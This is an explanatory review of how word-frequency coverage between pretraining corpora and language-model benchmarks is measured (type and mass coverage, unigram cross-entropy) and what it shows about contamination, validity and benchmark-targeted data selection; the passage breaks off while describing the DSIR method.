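# Word-frequency coverage of benchmarks in pretraining text, and what it shows about contamination and validity

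## Benchmarks, training text and what a score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare language models. People usually take a high score as evidence that a model knows a subject or can reason about it. But language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and that text may already contain the words of a test, the facts needed to answer it, or the test questions with their answers. Word-frequency coverage measures the mildest of these overlaps, which is how many of a benchmark's words are common in the training text.

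Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, trained models from scratch on several collections of web text. They reported that models did better on a benchmark when the word frequencies in their training text were closer to the benchmark's. "Out of distribution" describes test material unlike the material a model learned from, so the title means that benchmarks resemble ordinary training text more than their users suppose. Chung and Kim, at the South Korean technology company NAVER Cloud and the university KAIST, posted that version in February. The revision of November 2026 has a milder title, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, and the milder conclusion that scores partly reflect a match in vocabulary, alongside the abilities the benchmarks exist to assess. How much either version establishes depends on how models learn and how researchers score them.

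### Pretraining and base models

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, developers run billions of tokens of text through the model and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This text is called the pretraining corpus. For open models, it comes mainly from Common Crawl, a non-profit's repeated snapshots of the web.

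A language model learns grammar, facts and stock phrases in the same way, because each makes the next token easier to predict. Nobody marks anything in the corpus as a fact. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that lists roses, dahlias and peonies and ends in "flowers". A model that gets better at predicting the last word has in effect learned that roses are flowers. It learns a fact about Virginia Woolf in the same way from a sentence that names the author of *A Room of One's Own*.

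This stage produces a base model, which continues text rather than following instructions. When researchers prompted an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Companies therefore train base models further, on instructions with suitable responses and on human preferences, before releasing them as chatbots. Nearly all of Chung and Kim's claims concern base models used zero-shot, meaning with no solved examples in the prompt.

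### How likelihood scoring marks an answer

Researchers can test a base model on multiple-choice questions, even if it does not follow instructions, by reading the probabilities it assigns to the answers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such testing, illustrates the method with a question from ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

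In the *cloze* format the prompt consists of the question and the word "Answer:". The examiner appends each option in turn and computes how probable the model finds it. Where an option runs to several tokens, the log-probabilities add up. As Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write it, the score of option *i* is

ℓᵢ = Σⱼ log P(aᵢʲ | x, aᵢ¹, …, aᵢʲ⁻¹)

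where *x* is the prompt and aᵢʲ is the *j*-th token of the option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "iron" a probability of 0.20, "magma" 0.08 and "quartz" 0.02, and that "basalt" splits into two tokens with probabilities 0.05 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.045. Iron comes out on top and the examiner marks the item correct. The model has not written a word.

The raw score has two known defects. It gives short options an advantage, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so many evaluators divide the log-probability by the option's length in characters. It also favors options that are probable whatever the question, and this defect is directly related to word frequency. A common correction divides the option's probability after the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:". Suppose the right answer is "iron", which has a probability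 of 0.002 after the bare prompt, and a wrong option is the rarer word "magma", with a probability of 0.0001. If the question makes iron 100 times as probable and magma 800 times, the raw score picks iron but the corrected score picks magma, and the model loses a mark. In other cases the correction can gain the model a mark. Gu and colleagues tried four scoring rules on 15 models. This correction gave the best accuracy for every model on OpenBookQA, another science test, and for none on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage. A word's frequency in the corpus can therefore plausibly affect a model's test score, and no single scoring rule eliminates that effect.

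In the *lettered* format, the prompt lists all the options as A, B, C and D, and the examiner compares the probabilities of the four letters, so the order of the options can affect the result. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that order cannot affect the result in the cloze format, because the prompt doesn't include the other options.

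These choices change scores considerably. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, Gu and colleagues found that published scores for Llama 3 8B were 60.2 in the cloze format and 78.6 in the lettered one. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, pretrained on different corpora, under two set-ups that differed in format and several other details. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (1 means the same order and −1 the exact opposite). This is a reason for caution about claims that one corpus makes better models than another, such as Chung and Kim's. Their evidence is stronger where results agree across many benchmarks and model sizes than where it rests on a single ranking.

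Likelihood scoring also needs access to a model's probabilities, which companies with closed models often do not provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, scores models with public weights by likelihood and the rest by their written answers.

### Four ways training text can resemble a test

A search of a pretraining corpus for text resembling the question about Earth's core would immediately find matching words. "Earth", "core", "iron" and "materials" occur on pages about gardening, apples, golf clubs and building regulations, but those pages don't help answer the question.

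A narrower search would find the fact that Earth's core is mostly iron. Encyclopedias and school websites state it in many different wordings, few of them phrased as a question. A model that answers the item correctly because its corpus contained such pages has learned a fact about geology.

The search would also find common phrases such as "Which of the following materials", which must occur in many quizzes on unrelated subjects. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) mention template strings such as "is to the left of the red ball", which can make a test item look copied when only the template text appears elsewhere.

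Last, a page might reproduce the ARC question itself, perhaps with the answer key. Only this is contamination in the usual sense. Jurafsky and Martin define contamination as a test set ending up in the training set, and they warn that the score will then overstate the model's performance. The definition leaves some cases unclear. Singh and colleagues ask whether the whole question must appear word for word, how much of it suffices if not, and whether one appearance among 1.4 trillion tokens gives a model any unfair advantage. A reworded copy of the question, which researchers now call soft contamination, is even harder to classify because it may share few phrases with the original yet reveal just as much.

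High word coverage alone doesn't show that a benchmark has leaked into the pretraining text. When a question is copied into that text, its words and phrases appear there too, but the same words can appear without the phrases or the question. A benchmark that has leaked in full will therefore have very high word coverage, and so will a new, unpublished benchmark written in plain English.

### Memorisation, generalisation and validity

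Memorisation is success that depends on the particular item or string having been in the training text. Generalisation is success on items absent from that text, through knowledge or skill that carries over. The two may not be strict opposites, and some right answers may not fit neatly into either category.

Jurafsky and Martin expect a good model, when asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, to give "Charles" a high probability as the next word, and then "Darwin". The model learns the fact from the corpus, which has many pages about Darwin, but the exact question may never have appeared there. They suggest that the corpus contained other authorship questions, such as one about *The Dream of the Red Chamber*, and that the model learned from these to follow such a question with a name. The model has memorised a fact and generalised how to use it. Nobody should object to this on a test of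 literary knowledge, since people also learn who wrote a book by reading.

Reasoning tests, by contrast, are meant to measure whether a model can work out an answer. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. A model trained on the worked solution could answer 6 without being able to multiply or divide. It would get the same mark as a model that did the arithmetic, but the mark would not be evidence that it can reason.

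Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, calls this "construct validity" and warns that where it is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. The same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. For example, full marks on ARC-Easy would be good evidence that a model knows school science, but much weaker evidence that it could work out the result of an unfamiliar experiment.

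Copied questions undermine even a knowledge test, because its few thousand questions are a sample of a subject with far more facts than anyone could ask about. A model's score is a fair guide to its knowledge of the rest of the subject if it learned the facts from ordinary text, but if the questions leaked into its training text, the score shows only how well it answers those questions.

A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show what its scores measure. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) compared benchmarks by how models perform on them and found high overlap among almost all of them. Some pairs from different subject categories were as closely aligned as pairs from the same category. Whatever raises a model's score on one test seems to raise it on many others. General ability would have this effect, and so might a general fit between the training corpus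 and the kind of English used in tests.

*An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) examined commonsense tests that depend on working out what a pronoun refers to, and found that models generally did better on items with close matches in the pretraining corpora. In response, it introduced KnowRef-60K, a new test set built from a source outside the usual corpora. It also noted that the overlapping items may have been easier because of some statistical quirk that involved no retrieval or memorisation. I think this caveat matters more when the overlap is only in words, since a question in everyday vocabulary about an everyday topic could be easy for any number of reasons.

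The blogger shash42 complains in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that people mean different things by "generalisation" when they discuss language models. In the traditional statistical sense, it means doing well on new samples from the same distribution as the training data. Current models also cope with novel phrasings and misspellings, so keeping the exact question and answer out of the corpus no longer guarantees a demanding test. On this account, a developer who has only a description of the test can gather data aimed at it. A model trained on that data might do well on questions absent from its corpus, and whether to call the test unseen would be a matter of taste.

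### A few words make up most of any text

A word type is a distinct word form, and a word occurrence is a single appearance of that form. For example, a sentence in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) begins "They picnicked by the pool, then lay back on the grass". That passage has 11 word occurrences but 10 types, because "the" appears twice.

Words repeat much more in longer texts. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2024), the 31 most frequent English word types make up 36% of all occurrences, and the top 256 make up half. In Hungarian, it takes the top 4,096 types to make up half. Hungarian builds long words out of stems and endings, so a single word form often expresses what English spreads over several short, frequently repeated words.

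Larger corpora keep adding rare words, with no apparent limit. Shakespeare's works contain about 31,000 types in 884,000 occurrences. The Google n-grams collection, with a trillion occurrences, has 13 million types, even excluding those that appear fewer than 40 times. Jurafsky and Martin give the usual rule of thumb, Heaps' law, as |V| = kNᵝ, where |V| is the number of types, N is the number of occurrences, and k and β are constants, with β often near 0.5. At that value, a corpus 100 times as large has about ten times as many types. Most of the new types are names and technical terms. The number of grammatical words, such as "of" and "a", stops growing early.

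The small corpus in *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) shows the whole pattern. It has about 9.9 million words of running text and 163,000 word types. Bylinina wanted to know whether a language model benefits from starting with word representations taken from pictures, and so had to find the words that label something in a set of annotated images. About 10% of the types did, and they cover 85% of the text. These words were chosen without regard to frequency, so the most frequent 10% of types must cover at least as much. The roughly 16,000 image-labelling types account for about 8.4 million occurrences, or about 500 each, while the other 147,000 types account for about 1.5 million, or about ten each.

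The same study shows how easily an effect of word frequency can be mistaken for an effect of pictures. Bylinina tested the models on pairs of sentences such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", where the model should assign the true one a higher probability. The model with a visual start scored about three percentage points higher than an ordinary model on pairs whose nouns both had picture-based representations, and about one point higher on the other pairs. But the words with pictures were also more common. When Bylinina reweighted the two groups to the same frequency profile, the gains were 1.2 and 1.0 points.

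Benchmarks are mostly in ordinary English, which consists mostly of a few thousand common words, so they share most of their words with any other English text. Chung and Kim found about 99.9% of the words in ARC-Easy, MMLU (a large test of academic and professional knowledge) and HellaSwag in each of the three corpora they compared, the great majority of them among the more common words. They also found that scores correlate with how closely the words match. This raises the question of what a benchmark's scores show when nearly all of its words are common in the training text.

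## How word coverage is counted

To measure word coverage, a researcher lists the words in a corpus and in a benchmark, with a count for each word. Every coverage figure summarises those two lists. The arithmetic is easy, but different summaries measure different things, and small decisions about method change the result.

### From text to word counts

The researcher first chooses a corpus. Chung and Kim trained their own models, so they could count words in the models' actual training text. They used four public collections of English web text: C4, DCLM, OpenWebText and FineWeb-Edu, which keeps educational pages. The choice is harder for a commercial model, because its developer seldom publishes the training text. The researcher must then count words in a public collection and assume that it resembles the training text.

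Most benchmarks come in several parts, or splits, some for training models and others for testing them. Chung and Kim next pool the text of every released split, taking the passage, question and all answer options from each item, but not the answer key. The count therefore describes the benchmark's published text as a whole, including many questions that nobody uses to score the model.

Words from wrong options count as much as words from the right one, so the question about Earth's core adds "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" to the list. The list would be the same if the correct answer were quartz. These counts therefore cannot show whether a corpus favors the right option, which is what matters in likelihood scoring.

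When researchers pool several benchmarks, those with more words count for more. In one pool of seven that Chung and Kim use, HellaSwag supplies 51% of the word occurrences, and SWAG, which also asks models to choose a continuation, supplies another 34%. ARC-Easy supplies only 1.1%, so a corpus can fit the pool well and still fit ARC-Easy badly.

The researcher then normalises both texts, which means deciding which differences in spelling to ignore, and splits them into words, usually at the spaces. Without normalisation, the question about Earth's core ends in "materials?", which is counted as a different word from "materials". Stripping punctuation merges the two. Lowercasing merges "Which" and "which", but also the month March and the verb "march". After that, a program counts how often each word occurs in each text.

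### Type coverage, mass coverage, head and tail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 1,000 words and a benchmark has ten.

| Word | Count in corpus | Running share of corpus | Count in benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 400 | 40% | 3 |
| water | 250 | 65% | 2 |
| heat | 150 | 80% | 1 |
| ice | 150 | 95% | 2 |
| melts | 49 | 99.9% | 0 |
| sublimes | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| deposition | 0 | – | 1 |

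Type coverage is the share of the benchmark's distinct words that appear at least once in the corpus. The benchmark has six distinct words and the corpus contains five of them, so type coverage is 5/6, or about 83%. Mass coverage is the share of all the words in the benchmark, counting repeats, that appear in the corpus. The only missing word, "deposition", accounts for one of the benchmark's ten word occurrences, so mass coverage is 9/10, or 90%.

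Both measures treat "sublimes", which occurs once in the corpus, the same as "the", which occurs 400 times. Head and tail shares distinguish common words from rare ones. The researcher ranks the corpus's words from most to least frequent and selects words from the top until they account for 80% of the corpus. In the example, these are "the", "water" and "heat". They supply six of the benchmark's ten occurrences, so the share on the corpus's top 80% is 60%. Raising the cutoff to 95% adds "ice" and increases the share to 80%. The remaining corpus words, "melts" and "sublimes", form the rare tail, which holds 10% of the benchmark. The last 10% is "deposition", which does not occur in the corpus.

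These shares depend on where the cut-off falls. "Heat" and "ice" tie at 150, and if "ice" ranked first, the share on the top 80% would be 70%. Something similar can happen with real corpora. Chung and Kim drew several samples of 8.5 billion tokens from C4 and compared each with Social IQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations. Words above the 95% line made up 97.83% of the benchmark's occurrences in one sample and 97.46% in another, a difference of about 4,000 occurrences out of 1.1 million. The most likely explanation is that a single word, frequent in Social IQA, was just above the line in one sample and just below it in the other.

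### Unigram cross-entropy

Unigram cross-entropy, or UCE, has no cut-offs. Imagine encoding the benchmark word by word, using a code in which the corpus's frequent words are short and its rare words long. In an ideal code, a word that makes up a share P(w) of the corpus costs −log₂ P(w) bits. A word that makes up a quarter of the corpus costs 2 bits, and one that makes up a thousandth costs about 10. UCE is the average cost of a benchmark word:

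UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the word's share of the benchmark's occurrences and the sum runs over all words.

A word missing from the corpus would have probability zero and an infinite negative log probability, so the researcher has to give it a small count, a step called smoothing. Suppose "deposition" gets a count of 1, which brings the corpus total to 1,001.

| Word | Bits per occurrence | Occurrences in benchmark | Bits in total |
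|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.323 | 3 | 3.970 |
| water | 2.001 | 2 | 4.003 |
| heat | 2.738 | 1 | 2.738 |
| ice | 2.738 | 2 | 5.477 |
| sublimes | 9.967 | 1 | 9.967 |
| deposition | 9.967 | 1 | 9.967 |

The benchmark's ten words total 36.12 bits, so UCE is 3.612 bits per word. Two of the ten words account for more than half of the total.

Part of this cost has nothing to do with the corpus. Even a code built on the benchmark's own word frequencies, which is the cheapest possible, would need some bits per word. That minimum is the entropy of the benchmark, H(Q) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ Q(w). The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log₂ (Q(w)/P(w)), which is the price of using the corpus's frequencies in place of the benchmark's own. It is zero only when the two sets of frequencies are identical. So

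UCE(Q, P) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

and in the example 3.612 = 2.446 + 1.166.

When a researcher compares two corpora on the same benchmark, H(Q) cancels out. For ARC-Easy, Chung and Kim report a UCE of 11.19 bits against FineWeb-Edu and 11.65 against C4. The gap of 0.45 bits is entirely a difference in divergence. It means that a word in ARC-Easy is, on geometric average, about 1.37 times as frequent in FineWeb-Edu as in C4. Testing whether a lower UCE goes with a higher score requires trained models.

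### Why UCE cannot rank benchmarks

H(Q) does not cancel when the benchmarks differ, so a repetitive benchmark can have a lower UCE than a varied one even when it fits the corpus less well. For example, if a second benchmark consists of the word "the" ten times, its UCE against the same 1,000-word corpus is 1.32 bits, compared with 3.612 for the first. Its entropy is zero, so all 1.32 bits are divergence, which is more than the first benchmark's 1.166.

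Real benchmarks can also have a low UCE and still be hard. Measured against FineWeb-Edu, ARC-Challenge has a slightly lower UCE than ARC-Easy, 11.08 bits versus 11.19. Yet a 3.36-billion-parameter model that Chung and Kim trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 38.8% on ARC-Challenge and 73.7% on ARC-Easy.

Subtracting H(Q) and comparing the divergences would be fairer, but not entirely fair, because benchmarks also differ in length. ARC-Challenge has about 110,000 word occurrences and HellaSwag about 8.3 million. A short text contains only some of the words its writers might have used, so its measured entropy tends to be too low and its measured divergence too high. These two errors cancel on average in UCE, although UCE is still noisier for a short benchmark.

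In the November version, Chung and Kim compared a pool of seven benchmarks with a pool of four others, without using a training corpus. The results give an idea of the sizes involved. Encoding the four with the word frequencies of the seven took 12.24 bits (10.73 of entropy and 1.51 of divergence). The reverse took 11.21 bits (10.21 of entropy and 1.01 of divergence). About half of the difference between the two UCE figures therefore comes from the more varied vocabulary of the four rather than from a worse match.

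The same algebra weakens one of Chung and Kim's reasons for counting single words instead of pairs or triples. In their February version, they object that cross-entropy based on *n*-grams, or runs of *n* words, contains an extra term. An *n*-gram model can use only the last *n* − 1 words, so it loses any information further back, and the term would remain even if the corpus and the benchmark were the same text. This is correct, but the term depends only on the benchmark, so it cancels along with H(Q) when a researcher compares corpora on a fixed benchmark, as Chung and Kim recommend. They give a better reason in the November version, which is sparsity. Many three-word runs in a benchmark are rare or absent even in a large corpus, so much of the result depends on the smoothing rule.

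### What the "Seen" column counts

The "Seen" column in Chung and Kim's main tables, with values around 99.9%, reports mass coverage. Their November caption instead describes type coverage, defining the column as the "fraction of benchmark vocabulary observed at least once". The counts printed in brackets beside the percentages show that the caption is wrong. For HellaSwag in FineWeb-Edu the count is 8,339,908, which is far too high for the number of distinct words in an ordinary English benchmark, given that all of Shakespeare has about 31,000.

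The neighboring columns confirm that "Seen" counts occurrences. They list 8,035,886 occurrences of words up to the 95% line and 304,022 occurrences of words in the rare tail, which add up exactly to the count under "Seen".

The difference matters because type coverage is noticeably lower than mass coverage. An appendix to the November version gives type coverage of 94% to 96% and mass coverage of about 99.96%. So roughly one distinct word in twenty never appears in the corpus, but these missing words account for only about one occurrence in 2,500. For example, if a benchmark has a million occurrences of 10,000 distinct words, and 500 of those words are missing from the corpus and occur once each, its type coverage is 95% and its mass coverage is 99.95%.

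Research on reading has long dealt with the same imbalance. In *How Large a Vocabulary Is Needed For Reading and Listening?*, Nation (2006) checked a million-word corpus of British writing against lists of English vocabulary. The list of the most common words accounted for 78% of the running text but 10% of the distinct words. Words that were not on any of his lists made up less than 3% of the running text but 35% of the distinct words.

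Mass coverage is the better measure of how familiar a benchmark's text is as a whole, but it is a poor guide to particular questions. A science question may depend on one technical term, and mass coverage barely drops if that term is absent from the corpus. Type coverage is more sensitive to such words, but it also gives a misspelling the same weight as a technical term like "photosynthesis".

Both kinds of coverage also rise with corpus size, because larger corpora keep adding rare words. For LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, mass coverage in FineWeb-Edu rose from 99.79% in a sample of 8.5 billion tokens to 99.84% in 26 billion and 99.86% in 60 billion. UCE stayed at 11.51 bits in all three samples because it depends on word proportions, which did not change.

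### How far the choices move the numbers

Lowercasing both texts lowers UCE by about 0.32 bits in Chung and Kim's tests. It can never raise UCE, because a merged word is at least as frequent in the corpus as each of its original forms. In the 1,000-word example, suppose that 40 of the corpus's 400 occurrences of "the" and one of the benchmark's three were originally "The". Counting "The" as a separate word would raise UCE from 3.612 to 3.975 bits.

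A shift of 0.32 bits is nearly as large as the 0.35-bit gap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM on ARC-Easy, so lowercasing only one corpus could accidentally reverse a ranking. Treating both corpora alike leaves the gap much the same.

The two versions of Chung and Kim's paper report the same results despite describing different counting procedures. According to the February version, they split the text at spaces with no normalisation and added one to the count of every word. According to the November version, they stripped punctuation, standardised variant forms of characters, kept capitals and smoothed only the words with a count of zero. Both versions give 11.1946 bits for ARC-Easy against FineWeb-Edu, for example.

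The two smoothing rules could give nearly the same figure on a corpus this large, where one extra count per word makes little difference. (In the 1,000-word example, adding one to every count doubles the frequency of "sublimes" and lowers UCE to 3.516.) But stripping punctuation merges "materials?" with "materials" and thousands of similar pairs, which should lower UCE noticeably, so at least one of the two descriptions is probably wrong for the printed numbers. The rankings of the corpora may well be unaffected, since the gaps persisted when Chung and Kim changed the treatment of capitals, but anyone who wants to compare a new figure with theirs should first reproduce one of theirs.

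The choice of sample matters less. Chung and Kim drew five separate samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three corpora. UCE on ARC-Easy had a standard deviation across samples of 0.008 bits or less, while the smallest gap between any two of these corpora was about 0.10 bits. Changing the sampling method has a larger effect. For the pool of seven benchmarks, a full count of text drawn at random from DCLM gave 11.17 bits, and a later count from a fixed sample gave about 11.08, but the differences between text selections changed by at most 0.03 bits.

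Including test questions in the count also made little difference. When Chung and Kim recomputed the seven benchmarks' word frequencies from the training splits alone, none of their UCE figures changed by more than 0.013 bits. Word frequencies can therefore hardly distinguish a benchmark's test questions from its training questions.

When a model's training corpus is secret, the choice of public substitute can change UCE substantially. On SciQ, a set of science questions, UCE is 11.47 bits against FineWeb-Edu and 12.03 against C4. A researcher who chose the corpus that less resembles a commercial model's training text could be off by more than half a bit.

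Although models process tokens, Chung and Kim count words, because different tokenisers split the same text differently and would mix the effect of the tokeniser with the effect of the corpus. The choice of unit affects types much more than occurrences. In Bylinina's small corpus, words with picture-based representations made up about a tenth of the types. That share rose to 38% with a tokeniser that had a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, and to 24% with one that had 100,000. The corresponding share of the running text was 85% for whole words and near 87% with either tokeniser.

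### Coverage of each question

Some researchers measure coverage for each test item rather than for the whole benchmark. BabyLM is a competition to train language models on corpora comparable in size to the language a child encounters. Its organisers had the opposite problem to Chung and Kim's, because many words in standard tests were missing from the training text. In the second round, they dropped every test example containing a word that occurred fewer than twice in either of two training corpora (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, 2024).

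This rule is very strict. If a benchmark has 98% mass coverage and its items are 50 words long, every item could contain an unseen word, and the rule would then delete the entire benchmark. In the 1,000-word example, it would remove any question containing "sublimes", even though the usual definition counts that word as covered.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on an earlier round, warns that because of these deletions, scores on the filtered tests are not comparable with published scores on the full ones. It adds that the filter controls only for words, so the remaining examples may still differ from the training text in sentence length, grammar and style.

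A word that passes such a filter may still be hard for a model to process. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026), a study of small models trained on two languages, notes that even a word that occurs in the training text can be split into fragments before it reaches the model, particularly if it is rare. A tokeniser usually keeps "water" whole but may split "sublimes" into pieces that also appear in unrelated words.

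### The 95% and 98% thresholds

The term "lexical coverage" is much older than language models. In research on reading, it means the percentage of running words in a text that the reader knows. It is meant to help teachers estimate how many words a learner needs to know to read a novel without help.

Hu and Nation (2000), in *Unknown vocabulary density and reading comprehension*, tested how the share of unknown words in a text affects comprehension. They gave learners of English a story with some of the less common words replaced by nonsense words, which nobody could know. When one word in five was nonsense, no reader understood the story adequately. At one in ten, a small minority did, and at one in twenty, a few more. With no nonsense words, most did. From a regression on these results, Hu and Nation estimated that most learners would need to know 98% of the words. Laufer had estimated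 95% in 1989. Using the 98% figure, Nation later calculated that a reader needs 8,000 to 9,000 word families for written English. A word family groups related forms, so "abbreviate", "abbreviated" and "abbreviations" count as one.

These thresholds are less firm than their fame suggests. *Unknown Vocabulary Density and Reading Comprehension* (Kremmel, Indrarathne and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 98% figure comes from only 66 students, and its own replication did not fully support that figure. *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension* (Schmitt, Jiang and Grabe) tested 661 readers in eight countries and found that comprehension rose more or less steadily with the share of known words, which leaves no natural place to set a threshold.

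Even firm thresholds would not carry over to language models, because a model does not necessarily know every word it has seen. Hu and Nation's readers knew what the ordinary words meant. A corpus covers a word that appears only once among billions, but the model may still be unable to use it. A model may also handle a word missing from its corpus by using familiar pieces of the word or the surrounding sentence. Nor would the thresholds separate the ten benchmarks on which Chung and Kim compared their corpora. Even LAMBADA, the least covered, has mass coverage of about 99.8%, so all ten would pass both thresholds against every corpus, including some on which small models barely beat chance.

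### Languages written without spaces

Splitting text at spaces works fairly well for English but fails for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words. The Chinese sentence 冰融化成水, "ice melts into water", would count as a single word. It could be counted as unseen even if the corpus contained the Chinese words for "ice", "melt" and "water" millions of times.

Chung and Kim calculated UCE for several languages in Global PIQA, a test of practical common sense, against the mostly English DCLM corpus. UCE was 19.8 bits for French, 20.9 for Spanish, 22.5 for German, 27.2 for Chinese and 28.8 for Arabic. A UCE of 11.2 bits, typical of an English benchmark, corresponds to a word that occurs about once in 2,400 words of the corpus, while the Chinese figure of 27.2 bits corresponds to one that occurs once in 150 million.

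The Chinese figure is high partly because an English corpus contains little Chinese, and partly because splitting at spaces makes most of that Chinese useless for matching. Arabic does have spaces, so its even higher figure must have other causes, such as the scarcity of Arabic in the corpus and the way Arabic attaches articles and some prepositions to the following word. Because so many words in these languages are absent or nearly absent from the corpus, the arbitrary count that the researcher gives to missing words can also substantially affect the result, whereas it hardly matters for English.

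A researcher can instead use a program that divides Chinese text into words, but these programs place word boundaries differently, so coverage depends on the program. Counting characters avoids that choice, but a few thousand common characters make up almost all Chinese writing, so nearly any text would have near-perfect coverage. Neither method would make the five UCE figures comparable, because the questions in Global PIQA are not translations of a common set. Each language is in effect a separate benchmark with its own entropy.

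## Training models on text chosen to match a benchmark's words

In Chung and Kim's comparison of web corpora, models tended to score better on a benchmark when their training corpus matched its words more closely, but corpora also differ in subject, style and quality. A fairer test trains models on different selections from one corpus. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, the November version of Chung and Kim's paper, by picking the documents that most improved the match with seven benchmarks. Scores on those seven rose. The reason is harder to establish, because picking documents for their words also changes the subjects they cover.

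### How the UCE-filter scores a document

The seven targeted tasks are four science tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ and OpenBookQA), the two continuation tests HellaSwag and SWAG, and PIQA, which asks how to do practical things. Kim and colleagues pooled the words of all seven into one distribution, Q. Their tool, the UCE-filter, takes each document *r* in the source corpus and calculates how UCE would change without it:

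ΔH = UCE(Q, P without *r*) − UCE(Q, P)

A document helps the match if UCE would rise and hurts it if UCE would fall. The filter ranks all documents by ΔH and keeps the top 20%.

A single document is tiny next to the corpus, so ΔH is very nearly proportional to a simple sum over the document's words, counting repeats:

ΔH ∝ Σ (Q(w)/P(w) − 1)

A word three times as common in the benchmarks as in the corpus adds 2 to the sum, one equally common in both adds nothing, and one half as common in the benchmarks subtracts 0.5. The filter skips words that never occur in the benchmarks. A page of false statements about geology would get the same score as a page of true ones that used the same words.

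Because the score is a sum, a long document that fits well outranks a short one that fits equally well. The documents selected from DCLM contain about 227 billion tokens, whereas a random sample of the same number of documents contains 155 billion. The selected documents are about 46% longer on average, so the two sets differ in length as well as vocabulary.

Kim and colleagues trained models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters from scratch, each on 70 billion tokens of selected or random text. They repeated every run with three training seeds, which set the model's random starting point and the order of the text, to see how much scores vary by chance. They also tested the models on four tasks they had not targeted when selecting text: LAMBADA, Social IQA, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

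### What happened to the scores

On DCLM, the smaller model's average accuracy on the targeted tasks rose from 58.85% with random text to 62.49% with selected text. Its average on tasks outside the target set fell from 46.57% to 46.22%, well within the variation between seeds. The larger model gained 3.31 points on the targeted tasks. On FineWeb-Edu, the gains were 2.73 points for the smaller model and 1.84 for the larger. Each of the seven tasks improved in all four comparisons.

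Kim and colleagues also varied how much of the ranking they kept. The table gives their results for the smaller model on DCLM, with UCE counted from samples instead of in full.

| Share of DCLM kept | UCE against the seven tasks (bits) | Targeted accuracy (%) | Out-of-target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.075 | 58.85 | 46.57 |
| 80% | 10.929 | 60.97 | 45.96 |
| 60% | 10.871 | 61.86 | 47.31 |
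| 40% | 10.836 | 62.17 | 46.29 |
| 20% | 10.801 | 62.49 | 46.22 |

Targeted accuracy rises by about 14 points per bit of UCE reduction, and the five selections lie almost on a straight line (r = −0.997). This correlation is limited evidence that UCE itself matters, because all five selections come from the same ranking. Anything else that changes steadily down the ranking, such as document length or the share of pages about science, would track accuracy about as well.

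More than half of the gain came from discarding the worst-matching fifth of the documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports a related result for quality classifiers, which are programs that pick out web pages resembling a set of well-written ones. Filtering with them improved scores, and much of the improvement came from removing bad pages. It did not come from the remaining text being closer to the well-written set. The UCE-filter may likewise owe some of its success to discarding pages that would teach a model very little.

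The relation between UCE and accuracy is looser outside that one ranking. The filter lowered UCE by 0.39 bits on FineWeb-Edu and 0.25 bits on DCLM, yet accuracy rose less on FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy also didn't rise most on the benchmarks that supplied most of the words. The smaller DCLM model gained 6.0 points on ARC-Easy, which supplies very few of the pooled words, and 2.8 points on SWAG, which supplies about a third. This comparison proves little by itself because some tasks are harder to improve than others, but the gains don't seem to depend simply on how many words each benchmark supplied.

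The flat out-of-target average also masks differences between tasks. For the smaller DCLM model, accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 60.67% to 64.34%, as large a gain as the average on the targeted tasks. BoolQ fell from 62.02% to 57.84%, with wide variation between seeds. CommonsenseQA stayed near the 20% expected from guessing, so it could hardly have shown an effect in either direction. LAMBADA accuracy rose in all four comparisons, so the filter helped on at least one test it did not target.

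### Two other ways to choose the text

Kim and colleagues gave the same seven targets to two older selection methods, DSIR and BETR. The results do not show larger score gains from methods that improve the word match more, which we would expect if matching words raised scores.

*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSIR, which aims to select documents that together resemble a target text. DSIR counts single words and pairs of neighboring words, so "Alice is eating" gives three words and two pairs. To keep the calculation small, it assigns every word and pair to one of 10,000 buckets and counts how many fall in each. It then divides the probability of a document's counts under the target text by their probability under the source corpus, and samples documents at random, favoring those with high ratios.

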